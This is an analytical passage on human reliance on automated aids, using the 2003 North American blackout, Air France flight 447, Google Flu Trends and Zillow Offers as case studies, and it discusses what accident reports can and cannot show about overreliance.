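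An analyst at MISO had switched off the state estimator's automatic runs, which took place every five minutes, while he traced a fault. He corrected the fault but forgot to switch the runs back on before he went to lunch. By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, a line in another company's area had failed. The estimator still assumed the line was working, so its results did not match the readings. MISO got no usable contingency analysis until 15:41.

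FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that their network was sound. When the neighbouring company, AEP, phoned again at 15:19 about the Star–South Canton line, the operator replied that the control room had received no alarms and so saw no problem. This resembles the omission errors of students in the flight simulator, but here the lack of alarms also led operators to reject correct information from other people. A FirstEnergy employee who had worked as an operator later told investigators that it was not unusual for alarms to fail, so the operators had some reason to doubt that a lack of alarms meant the network was sound.

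### How three lost lines became a cascade

The alarm failure did not disconnect any lines. The first three major lines failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall, and none was carrying more than its emergency rating.

These failures grew into a blackout because the network was nonlinear. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, and any that become overloaded heat up, sag and may disconnect too. The loss of Hanna–Juniper raised the load on Star–South Canton from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Power also shifted to smaller lines, sixteen of which eventually failed. Sammis–Star then disconnected at more than 120% of its rating because a protective relay could not distinguish the overload from a distant short circuit. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

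The danger would have been hard to see from the loads alone. The Task Force simulated more than 800 possible failures in the network as it stood just before 15:05, and none would have pushed a line or voltage past its limit. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, every remaining line was still within its normal rating, but some further failures would now have caused dangerous overloads. Contingency analysis is designed to find such cases. FirstEnergy's own contingency analysis was probably running that afternoon, but investigators found no sign that anyone consulted it. The operators therefore underused contingency analysis while relying too much on another aid.

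Working alarms might have given the operators time to act. The Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, would have prevented the wider blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line failed. But the simulation tested only the network's response, so it cannot show that operators with working alarms would have cut off so many customers. They had no simulator training for emergencies, and FirstEnergy had no system to cut off demand automatically.

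### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The most detailed account is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigation agency. It draws on the flight recorders, which search teams raised from the seabed nearly two years after the crash.

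The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

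A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air increases, but only up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the wing stalls and loses lift, and a pilot who raises the nose further makes the stall worse. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which feels wrong in an aircraft that is already falling.

The stall warning made this harder to recognise. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds while the co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. It stopped at about the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute and the computers had classed all the recorded speeds as invalid. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, valid speeds returned and the warning resumed. The warning was therefore silent both in normal flight and deep in a stall, and a pilot who used it to judge the controls would have learned to pull up.

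This flaw may help explain why the crew did not recover from the stall. It does not explain how the stall began, because the warning had sounded correctly at first and the crew ignored it, which was underreliance on the warning, whatever their reason.

The flight director may have caused the opposite problem, overreliance, if the pilot was following it. It shows crossbars that indicate which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed, but the crew had not switched the flight director off, so the bars could return and prompt the pilot to raise the nose. The recorders stored his control movements, but they could not capture what he was looking at and did not store the speed displayed on his side of the cockpit.

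All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, the co-pilot at the controls as recently as four months earlier. But the exercise simulated a failure shortly after take-off, with the normal flight-control protections working and no alarm sounding, so it prepared them poorly for the same failure at high altitude, at night, with several warnings at once. French rules also did not require specific teamwork training for two co-pilots flying without the captain. The accident fits Bainbridge's warning that automation can leave people to take over a difficult task they have had little practice at better than it fits the simpler explanation that the pilots trusted a computer.

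### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used online searches to estimate how many visits to doctors in the United States were for flu-like illness. It was meant to provide this figure sooner than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes it from medical reports, usually after a delay of about two weeks.

The developers of Google Flu Trends looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance. Others match because they peak in winter, as flu does. The developers removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason, but they could not be sure of finding every such term. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season, and the developers revised the model that year.

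The new version of Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. It overshot the actual level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point in the next season its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

The errors were usually in the same direction from week to week, which made them easy to reduce. Suppose the service estimated that 6% of visits two weeks ago were for flu-like illness, and the CDC's report now gives 4%. If the service's estimate for this week is 6.3%, subtracting the known error of 2 points gives 4.3%. A fuller correction combined the service's estimates with older CDC reports, past errors and the time of year. The table shows how far, on average, each method's estimates were from the CDC's eventual figures over a period not used to fit the models.

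| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC reports and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both, with correction for past errors | 0.232 |

The correction more than halved the service's error. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than estimates from CDC data alone, so the searches contained useful information. Google had built the service as a faster alternative to the official reports, but it would have worked better as an addition to them.

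A likely cause of these errors was feedback between Google's search engine and its users. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Such changes can increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu. Google had therefore caused a regime change in the data its own model relied on. Alarming news coverage may have added to the errors in the winter of 2012–13, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates. The nonlinearity of epidemics had little to do with the errors, because the service estimated current illness and did not have to predict how an outbreak would develop.

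In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) state that these problems are not inherent in the use of big data. That seems right, since the correction needed only data that already existed. But Google Flu Trends did not improve quickly. Google announced changes in October 2013, and the title of the same team's paper on the following winter begins "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick".

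These figures show that an aid was wrong, but not that a hospital hired too many nurses or a health agency moved vaccine to the wrong place because of it, so they don't measure overreliance. Measuring it would require records of what people decided after seeing the estimates and what they would have done otherwise.

### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, ran a programme called Zillow Offers that bought houses from their owners and resold them, relying partly on its own computer estimates of their value. In November 2021, after buying many houses for more than it expected to sell them for, the company announced that it would close the programme and said that house prices had proved too hard to forecast.

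A house buyer of this kind faces a delay like the one in the beer game. It sets a price today, sells the house months later, and keeps signing contracts in the meantime. If it assumes prices will keep rising but they level off instead, it will own a large stock of overpriced houses before the first disappointing sales appear in its records.

A model that is right on average can also lose money, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model values ten houses at $300,000 each, but five are worth $310,000 and the other five, which have hidden damage, are worth $290,000. If the owners know this and the company offers $300,000 for each house, only the owners of the damaged houses will sell. The company loses $10,000 on every purchase, although the model's average error over all ten houses is zero. This example illustrates a general risk and does not reconstruct Zillow's losses.

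The losses do not show how far Zillow's staff relied on the model. Staff may have over-relied on it by accepting estimates that were too high, or managers may have made a business decision to go against it, raising offers above the estimates to buy more houses, or both. Separating these causes would require the model's estimate for each house, any change staff made to it, and the final offer.

### Mechanisms without rates

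Accident reports can reveal combinations of failures that no laboratory would stage. An experimenter might disable an alarm, but would probably not also disable a monitoring program at a second organisation and have a repair crew report the wrong line. It would also be unethical to put pilots in a real stall to see how they respond to a misleading warning. One well-documented case proves that such a chain of events is possible, and engineers can then look for the same weakness elsewhere.

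Investigators can sometimes test what would have happened under different conditions. The Task Force matched its simulation of the eastern grid to readings at more than 1,500 locations before using it to test the effect of cutting demand. Its conclusions about the network are therefore fairly reliable, but no comparable model exists for the people in the control room.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often aids do harm, because they leave out the accidents that the aids prevent. Suppose an industry would have 100 accidents in ten years without a certain aid, and the aid prevents 80 of them but causes 10 new ones. Investigators then write 30 reports. A third of these are about accidents that the aid caused, even though it cut the total by 70%.

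Failures that cause no serious harm are also easy to miss. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before without causing a blackout. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330 and A340 aircraft, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. After the crash, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more cases that had not appeared in its safety reports. None of those 15 flights crashed, so the failure of the speed readings was not enough by itself to cause the accident.

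One crash among 16 such failures is too little evidence to estimate how often they end in a crash, because the count covers one airline, it may be incomplete, and some of the failures were probably milder than the one on flight 447. The other 15 flights are more useful as a comparison group. If their crews also faced a stall warning and false speed readings but kept the aircraft level, investigators could look for what they did differently.

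### Hindsight and the operator

A timeline makes an accident look easier to prevent than it was. The blackout table lists the important events in order and omits the rest of a busy afternoon. FirstEnergy's staff received the same clues in separate phone calls, which they seldom told each other about. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator worked across the hall from the others.

Some of the clues were also wrong or ambiguous. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line, but the operator could see power flowing on that line. The crew had seen the nearby Hanna–Juniper line fail. AEP, whose warnings proved correct, had decided at 15:20 to treat some of its own evidence as a "fluke". The companies also used different limits for Sammis–Star. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical load), while its neighbours used an emergency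 limit of 1,076, so a load of 1,200 would have been an emergency only by the neighbours' limit.

Even allowing for hindsight, it is fairer to criticise the operators for not checking the state of the line than for failing to foresee the cascade. Checking would have taken little time and a blackout does great harm, so it was worth doing even if only one puzzling call in a hundred meant serious trouble.

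The evidence about who knew what is also less certain than the times in a report suggest. A FirstEnergy log has an entry for 14:14 about the loss of alarms. If an operator wrote it then, at least one person knew about the failure almost immediately and apparently did not warn the others, which was a failure of communication. But the operator may have added the entry later, after working out when the last alarm had arrived. In that case, not noticing the loss of alarms at the time was an omission error. The log does not show which happened.

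Short summaries of accidents tend to blame the operator. OGJ's *Task force* (2004), a trade-press article on the final report, lists "operator error" first among the causes of the blackout, followed by line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which a grid needs to keep its voltage up. The Task Force named four groups of causes: poor understanding of the network's weaknesses, poor awareness of its condition on the afternoon of the blackout, overgrown trees, and inadequate support from the regional coordinators. It said the lack of reactive power was not itself a cause, and blamed the policies and management behind it.

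That emphasis on organisations comes partly from how the investigators defined a cause. The Task Force looked for causes among those whose duty was to anticipate problems and prepare for them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry body that set reliability standards, states that the causes "did not result from inanimate events" such as the failure of the alarm processor. Under this definition, an investigator cannot conclude that the software caused the blackout. The definition is practical, because a company can change how it tests software or cuts trees. But a count of causes across many accident reports will depend partly on how each investigation defined the word.

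The French investigation had no mandate to assign blame, yet five of the six events in its summary of the accident describe what the crew did or failed to do. BEA's 41 recommendations are much broader, covering pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, certification, the use of reports from earlier incidents, and the authorities that supervise airlines. Someone who read only the list of events might conclude that the airline needed better pilots and see no reason to change the stall warning.
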